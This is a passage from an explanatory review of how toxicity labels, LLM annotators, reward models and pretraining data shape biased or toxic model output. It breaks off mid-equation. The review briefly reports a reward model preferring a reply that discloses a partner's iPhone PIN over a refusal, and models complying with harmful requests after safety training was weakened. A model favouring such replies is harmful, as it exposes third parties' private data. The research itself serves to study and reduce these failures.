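Changing the training labels moved the result by one percentage point and changing the test labels moved it by four, so in this experiment it mattered more whose judgement counted as correct than whose judgement the classifier had learned from. Binns and colleagues describe the result as more false positives for women, but the classifiers passed harmless comments about equally well whether men's or women's labels counted as correct. They more often missed comments that women found toxic than comments that men found toxic. The women's average may have been harder to predict, because women agreed with one another slightly less and fewer of them had rated each comment. The researchers chose gender because it gave them large, balanced samples,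 and they did not mean to draw general conclusions about men and women.

A rater's beliefs can affect toxicity labels more than the rater's demographic group does. *Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) reports two studies in the United States. In one, 641 people rated the same 15 posts. In the other, 173 people rated 571 posts, and each post had two white conservative, two white liberal and two Black raters. The raters also answered questions about their attitudes, including a scale of racist beliefs.

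Raters who scored higher on racist beliefs found posts prejudiced against Black people much less racist (r = −0.57). For posts in African American English, the correlation between racist beliefs and ratings of racism was only 0.09, and racist beliefs were not significantly associated with how offensive the 641 raters found the posts. In the study with more posts, conservative raters found the dialect somewhat more offensive. The paper's abstract presents the two findings together, but the evidence that prejudice makes raters overlook racism is much stronger than the evidence that it makes them rate the dialect more harshly.

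Sap and colleagues found no significant difference in how harshly white and Black raters judged posts in African American English, though they had expected white raters to be harsher. A developer who hired more Black raters and showed them the same isolated tweets might therefore get much the same labels. The 2019 experiment suggests that changing what raters see would affect the labels more.

Posts *about* a group raise a separate issue from posts in a group's dialect. For *ModelCitizens*, Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) collected 40,000 ratings of 6,822 posts that mentioned one of eight groups, such as Muslims, women or Asian people. Six people rated each post, half of them members of the group and half not. The two halves disagreed on 27.5% of the posts, and outsiders were more likely to call a post toxic. Outsiders rated posts about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women as more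 toxic than insiders did, but they rated posts about Asian people as less toxic, missing harm that insiders saw.

The 27.5% figure probably overstates the effect of membership. Agreement among the raters was modest, with a Krippendorff's alpha between 0.30 and 0.47, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, so two panels of three insiders would also have disagreed about many posts. Outsiders were consistently harsher about some groups and more lenient about another, which is better evidence that membership matters because chance would not produce that pattern.

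Suvarna and colleagues also added a comment before and after many of the posts. This context made raters more likely to call posts about Muslims, women and Black people toxic, and less likely to call posts about the other groups toxic. Context therefore doesn't always make raters more lenient, although it did in the 2019 experiment. A language model wrote the posts and comments, so the rates may differ for real conversations.

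The researchers treat insiders' ratings as correct, and by that standard existing toxicity systems were right only 63.6% of the time on average. This standard is a value judgement, though a defensible one when the question is whether a post would hurt members of the group. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, distinguish three causes of disagreement among raters. Raters may have misunderstood the task, for example by judging a user's question instead of the chatbot's reply. The rules may be vague, as when a ban on "offensive language" leaves unclear whether someone may quote it for teaching. Or raters may hold different values. Better training helps with misunderstanding and clearer rules help with vagueness, but neither removes a conflict of values, and a majority vote hides it.

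Asking raters to explain themselves is expensive, and people often report their own reasons inaccurately. Oesterling and colleagues instead infer each rater's rules from the labels. Their program marks which of 483 concepts, such as ammunition, each text contains, then fits a simple model for each rater to predict which texts that rater will call unsafe. When the raters were language models, the predictions were right more than 80% of the time. If the models fitted to two raters give different weight to the same concept, a developer knows where to look for an ambiguous rule or a difference in values.

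### Language models as annotators

Developers and researchers increasingly use language models to label text. Matched-text tests are much easier to run on models than on people, who tire and remember earlier versions of the same text. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) reports the largest such test on race. Between January and March 2026, Törnberg collected more than 4 million judgements from 19 language models from nine organisations, including versions of GPT-5, Claude, Gemini, Llama and DeepSeek.

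The first experiment used 211 short self-introductions with a blank for the name. One read, "Hi, I'm {NAME}. I enjoy quiet moments at home. Routine suits me fine." Törnberg filled the blank with 200 first names that Americans associate with Arab, Asian, Black, Hispanic or white people, 40 for each group. A model then answered yes or no to one of 39 questions, such as whether the person was intelligent, lazy or hireable. Each comparison paired a minority name with a white name of the same gender in the same text.

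In the second experiment, Törnberg changed the dialect but kept the content the same. He wrote 15 introductions and 20 messages expressing confrontation or frustration in Standard American English, then applied documented features of African American English to each, such as habitual "be", "ain't" and multiple negation. The models answered 14 questions about the introductions and judged whether the messages were toxic or angry. The gaps below are differences in the percentage of "yes" answers, averaged over the 19 models. The baseline is white names for the name comparisons and Standard American English for the dialect comparisons.

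| Cue | Judgement | Average gap (points) | Models with a gap in this direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black names | Aggressive | +1.2 | 18 |
| Black names | Self-disciplined | −6.0 | 18 |
| Asian names | Intelligent | +4.3 | 17 |
| Asian names | Confident | −3.6 | 18 |
| Hispanic names | Poor | +2.2 | 18 |
| Arab names | Warm | −2.4 | 16 |
| Arab names | Hireable | +7.6 | 19 |
| Black names | Hireable | +3.1 | 19 |
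| African American English | Toxic | +9.1 | 18 |
| African American English | Angry | +15.3 | 19 |
| African American English | Hireable | −30.5 | 19 |
| African American English | Professional tone | −77.4 | 19 |

The effects of names were small. Of 2,964 combinations of model, question and group, 116 showed a significant gap after correction for the number of tests. The gap in aggression for Black names was significant in only one model. Törnberg relies more on how many models lean the same way. Agreement among 18 of 19 would be very unlikely by chance if the models were independent, but they are not, because they learned from overlapping text and judged the same introductions. Some results also contradicted the stereotype. For example, 18 of the 19 models rated people with Arab names as less angry.

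Dialect had much larger effects. In the most extreme case, Llama 4 Maverick rated the tone professional for 94% of the introductions in Standard American English and none in African American English. It also classified 22% of the speakers of African American English as having been to prison, and none of the speakers of Standard American English. Törnberg argues that nothing linguistic justifies rating the dialect unprofessional, even if American offices treat it that way, because it is a complete, rule-governed variety. Office convention would not justify the prison or toxicity judgments in any case, since the content was identical. The toxicity gap is smaller than the others, though, and rests on only 20 pairs of messages.

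The hireability result is odd because the language models favoured Arab and Black names in all 19 cases and Asian names in 17, whereas studies that send fictitious applications to real employers have found that minority names get fewer calls back. There was no consistent gap for Hispanic names. Törnberg suggests that instruction tuning, the part of post-training that teaches a model to follow instructions, has overcorrected. Auditors check for name discrimination in hiring more often and more easily than for any other bias, so developers may have worked hardest to remove it. They may have overlooked dialect because it is harder to audit, which would explain why the same models penalise the dialect so heavily when judging hireability.

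He offers this tentatively, and the experiment cannot confirm it, because he did not compare the models before and after instruction tuning. The explanation would also have to account for why Hispanic names did not benefit. Whatever the cause, an auditor who tested only names and hireability would conclude that these models favour minorities.

A matched-text test depends on the texts having the same meaning. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) uses a language model to translate real tweets from the dialect into Standard American English and then back again. If a model gives the original and the back-translation different labels, the translation may have changed the meaning, so a stricter version of the test leaves that tweet out. Across six open models, the sentiment label (positive, negative or neutral) differed between the two dialects for 15% to 53% of the pairs. For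 Google's Gemma 3, the stricter test lowered the figure from about 15% to only 13%, so bad translation explains little of its inconsistency. The same check would work for toxicity labels.

### How a scorer can create a gap

A scorer that makes more false alarms about one group will report a difference in toxicity even where none exists. Suppose that 5% of the texts from each of two groups, A and B, are truly toxic. The scorer detects 80% of the toxic texts in both groups, but it wrongly flags 2% of A's harmless texts and 10% of B's. If $p$ is the true rate, $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the false-alarm rate, the measured rate is

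$$m = p\,d + (1-p)\,f.$$

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic and flagged | 4.0% | 4.0% |
| Harmless but flagged | 1.9% | 9.5% |
| Measured toxicity | 5.9% | 13.5% |

B looks more than twice as toxic as A, but seven in ten of B's flagged texts are harmless. False alarms make up so many of the flagged texts because harmless texts outnumber toxic ones by 19 to 1. With the false-alarm rates that Sap and colleagues found in 2019, 9.0% and 46.3%, the measured toxicity rates would be 12.6% for A and 48.0% for B.

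Solving the equation for $p$ recovers the true rate:

$$p=\frac{m-f}{d-f}.$$

For A this gives $(5.9-2)/(80-2)=5\%$, and for B $(13.5-10)/(80-10)=5\%$. The gap disappears if the researcher knows each group's own detection and false-alarm rates. A researcher who knew only the average false-alarm rate of 6% and used it for both groups would get −0.1% for A and 10.1% for B, which would widen the gap from 7.6 points to about 10.

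The rates also have to be precise. Estimating the false-alarm rate by checking 200 of B's harmless texts by hand gives a standard error of about 2 points. B's true toxicity would come out at 7.6% if the estimate were 8% instead of 10%, and at 2.2% if it were 12%. The sample must resemble the texts being scored, since a false-alarm rate from tweets may not hold for a chatbot's replies, and the scorer must not change in the meantime. Most importantly, the checkers have to decide which of the 200 texts are harmless. If they share the original raters' view of the dialect, they will find few false alarms and the correction will leave the gap in place.

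Errors can also hide a real gap between groups. Suppose 10% of the texts about group B are toxic but only 5% of those about group A, and the scorer wrongly flags 2% of the non-toxic texts about each group. If it detects 80% of the toxic texts about A but only 41% of those about B, it flags 5.9% of all texts about each group. This could happen if people abuse group B through insinuation that the raters, and therefore the scorer, failed to recognise.

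The formula corrects a rate for a whole group, which is what someone grading a chatbot needs. It cannot identify which texts the scorer got wrong, so it doesn't help a person whose harmless comment a website has hidden. If the website raises the score at which it hides comments to spare speakers of a dialect, it also gives those speakers less protection from abuse, as Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) point out in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*. They tested five open moderation systems in 11 languages on pairs of harmful and harmless messages with similar wording. In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system was worse than an individual native speaker at telling the messages apart. Changing the threshold cannot fix this when a system scores a harmless message as more toxic than a harmful one.

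The formula also doesn't help someone who has used the scorer to clean training data. With the rates above, cleaning would remove 10% of B's harmless texts and only 2% of A's. Xu and co-authors drew attention to this harm in 2021. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues draw on their work in *Bye Bye Perspective API* (2026) and write that filtering by toxicity score disproportionately removes African American English and writing by and about LGBTQ+ people. Language models trained on the filtered data then understand these communities less well and are worse at writing as they do.

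Detoxification of this kind can also appear to work when it has only removed a dialect. Suppose that a chatbot writes a fifth of its replies in B's dialect and that 5% of its replies are toxic, whether or not they are in the dialect. The reported toxicity is $0.8\times5.9+0.2\times13.5=7.4\%$. If training stops the chatbot from using the dialect and changes nothing else, the reported toxicity falls by a fifth, to 5.9%, while the true rate stays at 5%.

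### Preference labels and reward models

Raters also shape chatbots more directly through a common form of post-training, in which they choose the better of two replies to the same prompt. A reward model learns to predict these choices and scores each reply, and the chatbot's training then favours high-scoring replies. If the raters dislike a dialect, the reward model may learn to give lower scores to replies in that dialect and so train the chatbot to avoid it.

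Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, tested 17 reward models on 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse reply, before and after a program rewrote the prompts and replies in African American English. Every model gave the better reply the higher score less often after the rewriting, by 4 percentage points on average, and the drop was significant for 12 of them. One prompt asked for a partner's iPhone PIN. The reward model scored a refusal higher in standard English, but in the rewritten version it scored a reply that gave out the number higher.

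It is less clear whether reward models penalize the dialect itself. When Mire and colleagues compared the scores of the same reply in both varieties, all 17 models favored standard English, many of them strongly. On 2,365 pairs in which people had written both versions, six models significantly favored standard English, nine favored African American English, and two showed no significant difference. The program's rewriting may explain much of the difference between the two sets of results. Speakers of the dialect who checked part of the method rated its output as only moderately natural, and a reward model might give a stilted sentence a lower score in any dialect. However, the human-written texts were not replies, so the researchers had to score them with an empty prompt, which is not how reward models are normally used.

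*The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026) also finds that reward models' preference between dialects is inconsistent. The models score isolated words found only in African American English higher than words found only in Standard American English. But when they score whole passages of reasoning, they penalise African American English by an amount that depends on the task and the model. So there is good evidence that reward models judge the dialect less accurately, but the evidence that they consistently score it lower is mixed.

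Neither result shows that the preference labels are the cause. A reward model is usually built from a language model trained on much more standard English than the dialect, which could explain the lower accuracy even if the raters were unbiased. To separate the two possible causes, a researcher would have to train the same reward model on the choices of different raters, as Binns and colleagues did with toxicity labels. Mire and colleagues note that the makers of preference data sets rarely document who the raters were.

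### The dependence on Perspective API

For almost a decade, researchers who wanted to measure toxicity usually used Perspective API, a free online scorer that Google's subsidiary Jigsaw launched in 2017. It grew partly out of the Wikipedia project and gives any short text a score between 0 and 1. At its peak it handled 500 million requests a day, including some from the New York Times comment section. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service will close after 31 December 2026 because AI has advanced and fewer people now need a separate tool for scoring toxicity. Jigsaw will not help users move to another tool.

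Hartmann and colleagues reviewed 241 papers that used or studied Perspective. Eighteen critiqued it and 83 tested it. The remaining 140 used it as a measuring tool: 50 to study online discussion, 29 to filter training data and 61 to evaluate language models. Any errors in Perspective's scores could have carried over into the findings of those 140 papers.

Many of these studies used the scores in ways the scores could not support. A score of 0.7 does not mean that 70% of people would find a text toxic, or that the text is more hurtful than one scored 0.5. Jigsaw normalised the scores on a set that was half toxic and half harmless, a mix that no real website resembles. Researchers nevertheless picked a cut-off, often 0.7, and treated everything above it as toxic. Some used the toxicity score to measure political incivility, which is not the same as toxicity. On tweets by members of the US Congress,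 Perspective's F1 score against human judgements of incivility was no higher than 0.33 at any cut-off, where 1 is perfect.

Jigsaw also retrained the model from time to time without numbering the versions. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023) examined how this affected published results. Many researchers test language models with RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings that Perspective had scored. When a later version of Perspective rescored the openings, about 10,000 changed from toxic to harmless and 232 changed the other way, so the number of toxic openings fell by 49%. The new scores also changed the ranking of 37 language models on a widely used benchmark. A developer who compared a new model's score with an older published one could have mistaken a change in Perspective for an improvement in safety.

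The most serious problem Hartmann and colleagues describe is circular evaluation. Researchers used Perspective's scores as labels to train new classifiers and detoxification methods, and then used Perspective to judge the results. A classifier that copied Perspective's false alarms about African American English would score better on such a test than one that avoided them. Also, if developers filtered a language model's training data with Perspective, grading the model with Perspective cannot show what the filter wrongly removed.

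Perspective also shows a bias that nobody outside the company can trace to a source. In a 2019 study by Sap and colleagues, Perspective gave "I saw his ass yesterday" a toxicity score of 95% and "I saw him yesterday" 6%, though speakers of African American English understand the first sentence as harmless. In their later study, Perspective's scores for posts prejudiced against Black people correlated somewhat better with the ratings of people high in racist beliefs (0.29) than with those of other raters (0.17), but this was a pilot, and the difference was just short of statistical significance.

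Such results show that a disparity exists but not where it came from. The raters may have been unusual, their instructions may have misled them, or the sample of comments may have been unbalanced. Jigsaw did not document the raters, the labelling procedure or the sources of the comments well enough for anyone else to change one of these and retrain the model. Hartmann and colleagues call the disparities "measurable but not explicable". They have asked Jigsaw to release the model versions and the annotation guidelines, and have saved Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 data sets so that later researchers can compare other scorers with Perspective. But a matched-text test needs scores for new sentences, and after the closure nobody will be able to obtain them unless Jigsaw releases the model.

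Their position paper offers examples as evidence of the circular loop but does not estimate how much the loop distorted results. They also warn against concluding that Perspective was worse than its rivals. Perspective's faults are well known partly because Jigsaw published so much about it, including an early finding that it scored "I am a gay man" as toxic.

The available replacements have similar weaknesses. Detoxify, a popular open scorer, was trained on data that Jigsaw released, so its scores reflect Jigsaw's idea of toxicity. OpenAI's moderation service is free, but the company can change the underlying model without changing its name. Many researchers now use a language model to judge toxicity instead. In Törnberg's experiment, 18 of 19 language models rated the same messages as more toxic on average when they were in African American English, so researchers who switch to one will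 still have to measure its false-alarm rate for each dialect.

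## Changing the training data and measuring the toxic output

The most direct way to test whether training data caused a model's toxic output is to retrain the model on different data and compare the results. Each version needs its own training run, which is expensive, so researchers have mostly tested models with one or two billion parameters (adjustable weights), far fewer than commercial chatbots have.

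### Removing toxic text

In an early experiment, reported in *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) avoided the cost of training a model from scratch by continuing to pretrain GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI had released in 2019. They trained one copy on web documents that Perspective had scored as non-toxic and another on documents it had scored as toxic. Each model then wrote 25 short texts per prompt, and the table shows how often at least one of the 25 scored as toxic.

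| Model | No prompt | Non-toxic prompt | Toxic prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-2 | 33% | 48% | 88% |
| Further training on non-toxic text | 9% | 23% | 59% |
| Further training on toxic text | 93% | 77% | 96% |

The percentages are high because a set of 25 texts counts if even one is toxic. With no prompt, they correspond to about 1.6%, 0.4% and 10% of single texts. So the choice of documents changed the rate about 25-fold with the same model and training objective. But further training does not undo the original training, and the toxicity that remained after training on the non-toxic documents could have come from GPT-2's first corpus or from another source.

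Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, trained 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters from scratch. They used Perspective to filter C4, a standard collection of web text, at several thresholds, the strictest of which removed 39% of it. Heavier filtering made the models produce less toxic text but also made them worse at recognising it, even after training on that task. Accuracy on question answering fell by an average of 2.7% under the strictest filter, though the smaller corpus may explain some of that drop. The opposite filter, which removed the least toxic 8% of documents, produced the models that recognised toxicity best.

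Longpre and colleagues also tried a quality filter, which keeps text resembling Wikipedia, books and other well-edited sources. The filter improved performance on most tasks, but it also made the models generate more toxic text. One likely reason is that books score well on quality but contain more profanity and sexual content than any other source they studied. That can't be the full explanation, because removing the *highest*-quality text also increased toxic generation. Developers can evidently change how toxic a model is with a filter chosen for another purpose, and the direction of the change would be hard to guess.

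Filtering hostile text out of a corpus can also make vulnerable groups more under-represented in it. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, reported this side effect after surveying 55 technical reports on language models and testing the filters they found. Hartmann and colleagues describe the same effect for Perspective. If a model trained on filtered text insults a group less often, this may be because it learned less hostility or just because it learned less about the group.

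### Adding toxic text to a clean corpus

Filtering toxic text out of a corpus also shrinks it. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) avoided this by keeping the amount of clean text constant and adding toxic text. They trained OLMo-1B, an open language model, on C4 plus posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum notorious for abuse. They raised the share of 4chan text from 0% to 25% in steps of 5 points and trained two models with different random seeds at each step.

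As Li and colleagues added 4chan text, their training data grew from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), so the models with more toxic data also had more training. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of filtering out dangerous knowledge, instead trained every model on 550 billion tokens, repeating some documents for the filtered models to reach that total. Neither design can hold everything else fixed. The extra text in Li and colleagues' study made little difference to general ability. When they compared models at the same number of tokens, accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, was 31.2% with no 4chan text, 32.8% at a 20% share and 31.4% at 25%.

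The models continued 3,000 prompts from each of two collections, RealToxicityPrompts and ToxiGen, whose toxic prompts target 13 demographic groups. Perspective scored the continuations for toxicity, reported here on a scale from 0 to 100. Without further treatment, toxicity rose as the share of 4chan text in the training data went from 0% to 20%, as the data explanation predicts.

They then applied several methods of making a model less toxic. The simplest was a written instruction to be respectful. Another, called steering, changes the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. The researchers found the components whose activations best separated toxic from harmless text, and shifted the activations of 30 of them away from the toxic direction as the model generated text. They also tested two kinds of post-training. Supervised fine-tuning uses example answers, and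 direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of better and worse replies. Each cell in the table gives the score of the model trained on clean text, then that of the model trained with 10% 4chan text.

| Treatment after pretraining | ToxiGen prompts | RealToxicityPrompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 → 49.5 | 31.2 → 46.1 |
| Written instruction | 32.1 → 29.1 | 31.0 → 24.8 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 → 16.3 | 24.8 → 20.1 |
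| Strong steering | 19.8 → 2.6 | 13.3 → 7.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 → 37.6 | 28.0 → 25.8 |
| DPO | 38.9 → 27.5 | 29.7 → 13.0 |

Adding 4chan text made the untreated model more toxic and every treated model less toxic. On the ToxiGen prompts, the same change in data raised toxicity by 8 points with no treatment and lowered it by 20 points with weak steering. How much the 4chan posts affected toxicity, and in which direction, therefore depended on what the developer did afterwards.

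With steering, toxicity was lowest when 4chan text made up 10% of the training data. It rose at higher percentages but stayed below that of the steered clean model. The two kinds of post-training produced a similar pattern.

| Share of 4chan text | DPO, ToxiGen | DPO, RealToxicityPrompts | Fine-tuning, ToxiGen | Fine-tuning, RealToxicityPrompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 38.9 | 29.7 | 39.3 | 28.0 |
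| 5% | 33.9 | 19.9 | 38.4 | 26.2 |
| 10% | 27.5 | 13.0 | 37.6 | 25.8 |
| 15% | 26.9 | 13.2 | 37.5 | 25.8 |
| 20% | 29.3 | 16.0 | 38.2 | 26.4 |

Li and colleagues expect the best share to differ for other models and recommend finding it by experiment. Model size may matter. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) reports that large models trained for long enough benefit from text that quality filters reject, while models with little training do worse when trained on it. That study measured general performance rather than toxicity.

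Strong steering also makes the models worse at predicting ordinary web text, especially the 4chan model, so comparing the two at full strength overstates the 4chan model's advantage. It raised the loss (a measure of prediction error, where lower is better) from 2.60 to 2.88 for the clean model and from 2.62 to 3.23 for the 4chan model. A fairer comparison is between the clean model under strong steering and the 4chan model under medium steering, which had a loss of 2.85. The 4chan model was then much less toxic on ToxiGen (8.2 against 19.8) but slightly more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts (14.3 against 13.3). Under weak steering, the losses were almost equal and the 4chan model was less toxic on both benchmarks.

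Why would toxic data help at all? Li and colleagues' explanation is that a network has to represent more features than it has dimensions, so the directions that stand for different features overlap. They define the entanglement of feature $i$ as

$$\mathcal{E}_i=\max_{j\neq i}|v_i\cdot v_j|,$$

where $v_i$ is a vector of length 1 pointing in the feature's direction. An entanglement of 0 means that a developer can push along that direction without disturbing any other feature. In a toy network with 12 features and four dimensions, features that were rare in the training data were more entangled than the rest, and became less so as the researchers added examples. If toxicity is rare in a clean corpus, then, pushing a model away from it will disturb unrelated features as well.

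The evidence that this happens in OLMo-1B is weaker. Simple classifiers that used the activations to detect toxic text were about one percentage point more accurate, on average, for a model trained with 25% 4chan text than for the clean model. The 4chan model also had more components that specialised in toxicity, which matters because steering uses only the best of them. However, strong steering worsened the 4chan model's predictions more than the clean model's, which would be unexpected if toxicity had become easier to separate from everything else. It also removed more toxicity from the 4chan model, so the steering may simply have been effectively stronger there.

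4chan differs from C4 in style and subject as well as in hostility, so the experiment measures the effect of adding 4chan rather than of adding prejudice alone. The scores are averages over all prompts, so they don't show whether the model became more hostile toward some groups than others, which a claim of bias requires.

### Safe data and unsafe requests

Other recent experiments measure whether a model complies with harmful requests, which is different from insulting a group, but their results are also evidence against simply removing bad text. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) trained models of 1.7 billion parameters on different versions of a web corpus. They then gave all the models the same safety training, followed by some harmless training on mathematics, which is known to weaken safety training. The model pretrained on unfiltered text complied with 38.8%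 of harmful requests, and the one pretrained only on the safest text complied with 43.8%. Adding unsafe text that a language model had rewritten to explain the dangers lowered the rate to 33.6%, and adding examples of refusals and moral lessons as well lowered it to 20.0%.

Maini and colleagues think the model trained on the safest text did badly because its training data contained no unsafe material, so it had not learned how to respond to such material. This explanation fits Li and colleagues' results. But the safest subset also covered fewer subjects, and the later versions added lessons in good behaviour, so the experiment did not isolate the effect of exposure to unsafe text.

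*Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) checked for two other problems with such comparisons. It varied only the last 500 million tokens of pretraining, using either web text or safety text, and gave both models the same post-training. The safety text made refusals more durable. In one test, 196 of the 1,000 prompts also appeared in the safety text's sources, so the researchers excluded those prompts. They had also repeated the safety text to reach 500 million tokens, which might have produced the effect, but a single pass through it worked nearly as well.

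In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) ran a larger experiment of the same kind on images. They trained versions of one image generator on sets of pictures that differed in size and in the share of unsafe pictures, such as those showing nudity, violence or hate. Each version made 10,000 pictures, nine-tenths of them from prompts meant to elicit unsafe content. For the versions trained on about 8 million pictures, an automatic classifier judged the following shares of the output unsafe.

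| Unsafe training pictures | 0% | 1.2% | 5% | 9.6% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe output | 16.6% | 20.6% | 25.5% | 26.4% |

Three other classifiers gave different absolute rates but the same pattern, and a second random seed changed the rates by less than half a percentage point. The proportion of unsafe pictures mattered more than their number. The same 96,000 unsafe pictures led to 26.2% unsafe output when the training set had 1 million pictures and 20.6% when it had 8 million. With harmless prompts, about 1% of the output was unsafe regardless of the training data.

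Friedrich and colleagues describe the increase from 1.2% unsafe pictures in the training data to 20.6% in the output as a 17-fold amplification. This is misleading because most of the prompts asked for unsafe pictures, and 16.6% of the output was unsafe even without any unsafe training data. When the researchers trained only on pictures that all four classifiers labelled safe, 13.6% of the output was still unsafe. They suspect that the generator combines harmless elements into unsafe scenes.

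They also changed the text encoder, the component that turns a prompt into numbers for the generator, while keeping the pictures the same. This let them compare versions of the model that differ in one part, which they couldn't do by changing only the data.

| Text encoder | No unsafe training pictures | 1.2% unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| T5-Gemma | 16.6% | 20.6% |
| CLIP | 14.7% | 18.5% |
| SafeCLIP | 9.6% | 13.0% |

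The unsafe pictures added about 4 points whichever encoder the model used, while replacing T5-Gemma with SafeCLIP removed at least 7 points. An experiment that varied only the pictures would have correctly shown that data causes unsafe output, but it would have missed the encoder's larger contribution. That contribution can't all be credited to the algorithm, because encoders also learn from data, and SafeCLIP's makers trained it to unlearn unsafe content.

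A data effect found under one algorithm therefore doesn't show that the algorithm contributed nothing. *Seq vs Seq* (2025) compares pairs of language models trained on the same text, one to fill in missing words and the other to predict the next word. The models that fill in missing words were much more likely to choose a gender-neutral pronoun for someone in a given occupation. Some of the difference may come from the measurement, because the researchers had to obtain the pronoun choices differently for each kind of model.

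Friedrich and colleagues' experiment gives little support to the idea that unsafe training pictures lead a model to produce hateful images. Sexual content and nudity rose steeply with the share of unsafe training pictures, but the category for hate, humiliation and harassment showed no significant trend. The researchers suggest that a model needs examples to draw a naked body, whereas whether a scene humiliates someone depends on context, which may come from the text encoder. They compared only seven training sets, so they could also have missed a modest effect.

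### Prejudice and accurate statistics

A corpus can associate nurses with women because its writers hold a stereotype, because most nurses are women, or both. Replacing the corpus would remove the association in any of these cases, so the experiments above cannot tell these causes apart. To address this problem, Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, compared what a model had learned with tests of human prejudice and with official statistics.

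They studied word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of about 300 numbers, so that words used in similar contexts get similar lists. Theirs came from a program called GloVe and 840 billion tokens of web text. To measure whether a word $w$ is closer to one set of words $A$ (such as "woman" and "she") than to another set $B$ ("man", "he"), they calculated

$$s(w,A,B)=\operatorname{mean}_{a\in A}\cos(\vec w,\vec a)-\operatorname{mean}_{b\in B}\cos(\vec w,\vec b),$$

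where the cosine is 1 if two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

The researchers compared the embeddings with human results on the Implicit Association Test, which measures how much faster people sort words when the pairings match their associations. The embeddings reproduced all the standard results that the researchers tried. Some were harmless, such as a preference for flowers over insects, but others were not. European American names were closer to pleasant words than African American names were. Female names were closer to words about family and male names to words about careers, with an effect size of 1.81, compared with 0.72 in people. Caliskan and colleagues point out that these two figures are not comparable, because one describes variation among words and the other variation among people.

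For the second standard, they compared how strongly each of 50 occupations was associated with women with the percentage of its workers who were women in 2015 US labour statistics. The correlation was 0.90. For names that both men and women have, the correlation with census figures was 0.84. *Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes* (2017) extended the comparison to text from different decades. A given strength of association corresponded to about the same percentage of women in an occupation in every decade, so the associations changed as the workforce did.

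Caliskan and colleagues call associations of this second kind "veridical", meaning true to the facts, and keep the word "prejudice" for the unacceptable ones. The embeddings don't mark the difference, because the link between "nurse" and "woman" and the link between an African American name and unpleasantness are both distances between vectors. As with the annotators' labels, we can tell them apart only with outside evidence, and no census could show the association with unpleasantness to be accurate.

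Even for occupations, a correlation of 0.90 does not rule out prejudice. It shows that the text ranks jobs in nearly the right order, but the ranking would be the same if writers exaggerated every difference. An accurate association can also reflect discrimination, since the statistics may record that employers kept women out of a profession.

Accurate statistics can also produce a harmful output once an algorithm acts on them. Turkish has one pronoun for "he" and "she", and Google Translate at the time turned a pair of Turkish sentences into "He is a doctor. She is a nurse." Caliskan and colleagues tested all 50 occupations and got "he" for most of them and "she" for about a quarter. The strength of each occupation's association with women almost perfectly predicted which pronoun appeared. The association varies by degrees, but the translation must use one pronoun, much like the invented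 chatbot that always picked the likelier continuation.

This study did not vary the data while holding the algorithm fixed, although it is often taken as proof that bias comes from data. The researchers used ready-made GloVe embeddings, then repeated the tests with word2vec embeddings trained on a different corpus, Google News. The two sets of gender associations for occupations were very similar (a correlation of 0.88), which makes it unlikely that either program created them. But the researchers write that GloVe greatly strengthens the signal in simple counts of which words occur together, and that raw counts had given much weaker results in a pilot study. GloVe may have exaggerated the associations or only removed noise that hid them, and a correlation with labour statistics can't show which.

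The distinction between prejudice and statistics affects how developers should treat a corpus. Caliskan and colleagues were sceptical of deleting associations from embeddings because "eliminating bias is eliminating information; eliminating prejudice takes more thought." A program that judges job applicants should not use the link between engineering and men, but a historian using old job advertisements to study who held which jobs needs that link. Caliskan and colleagues preferred to let a system learn such associations and to control separately how it acts on them. Li and colleagues' steered models provide some evidence that this can work for toxicity, at least in small models.

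## Tracing a toxic output back to training examples

Retraining on an altered corpus can show that a kind of text affects a model's outputs, as the 4chan experiments did, but it doesn't identify which documents led a chatbot to a particular insult. To find them by brute force, a developer would have to remove one document, retrain the model, compare the outputs, and repeat this for every document in the corpus. Training data attribution methods estimate the results of those retrainings without carrying them out.

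### The influence function

In *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017), Koh and Liang adapted the best-known of these methods from robust statistics. It starts from a trained model whose parameters $\hat\theta$ make the average loss over $n$ training examples as small as possible. At that point the examples pull the parameters in different directions and the pulls cancel out. Now give one example $z$ a little extra weight $\epsilon$. Its extra pull moves the parameters until the slope of the loss balances it. Where the loss curves steeply, a small move is enough, and where it is nearly flat, the parameters have to move further. If $\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$ is the gradient of the example's loss and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives that describes the curvature, the balance is

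$$H\,\Delta\theta+\epsilon\,\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \Delta\theta=-\epsilon\,H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta).$$

The remaining step is to translate this change in the parameters into a change in the output. Let $\phi$ be the output of interest, such as the probability of an insult. Its gradient $\nabla\phi$, the test gradient, measures how much the output changes as each parameter moves. The influence of $z$ is the product of the test gradient, the inverse curvature matrix and the training gradient:

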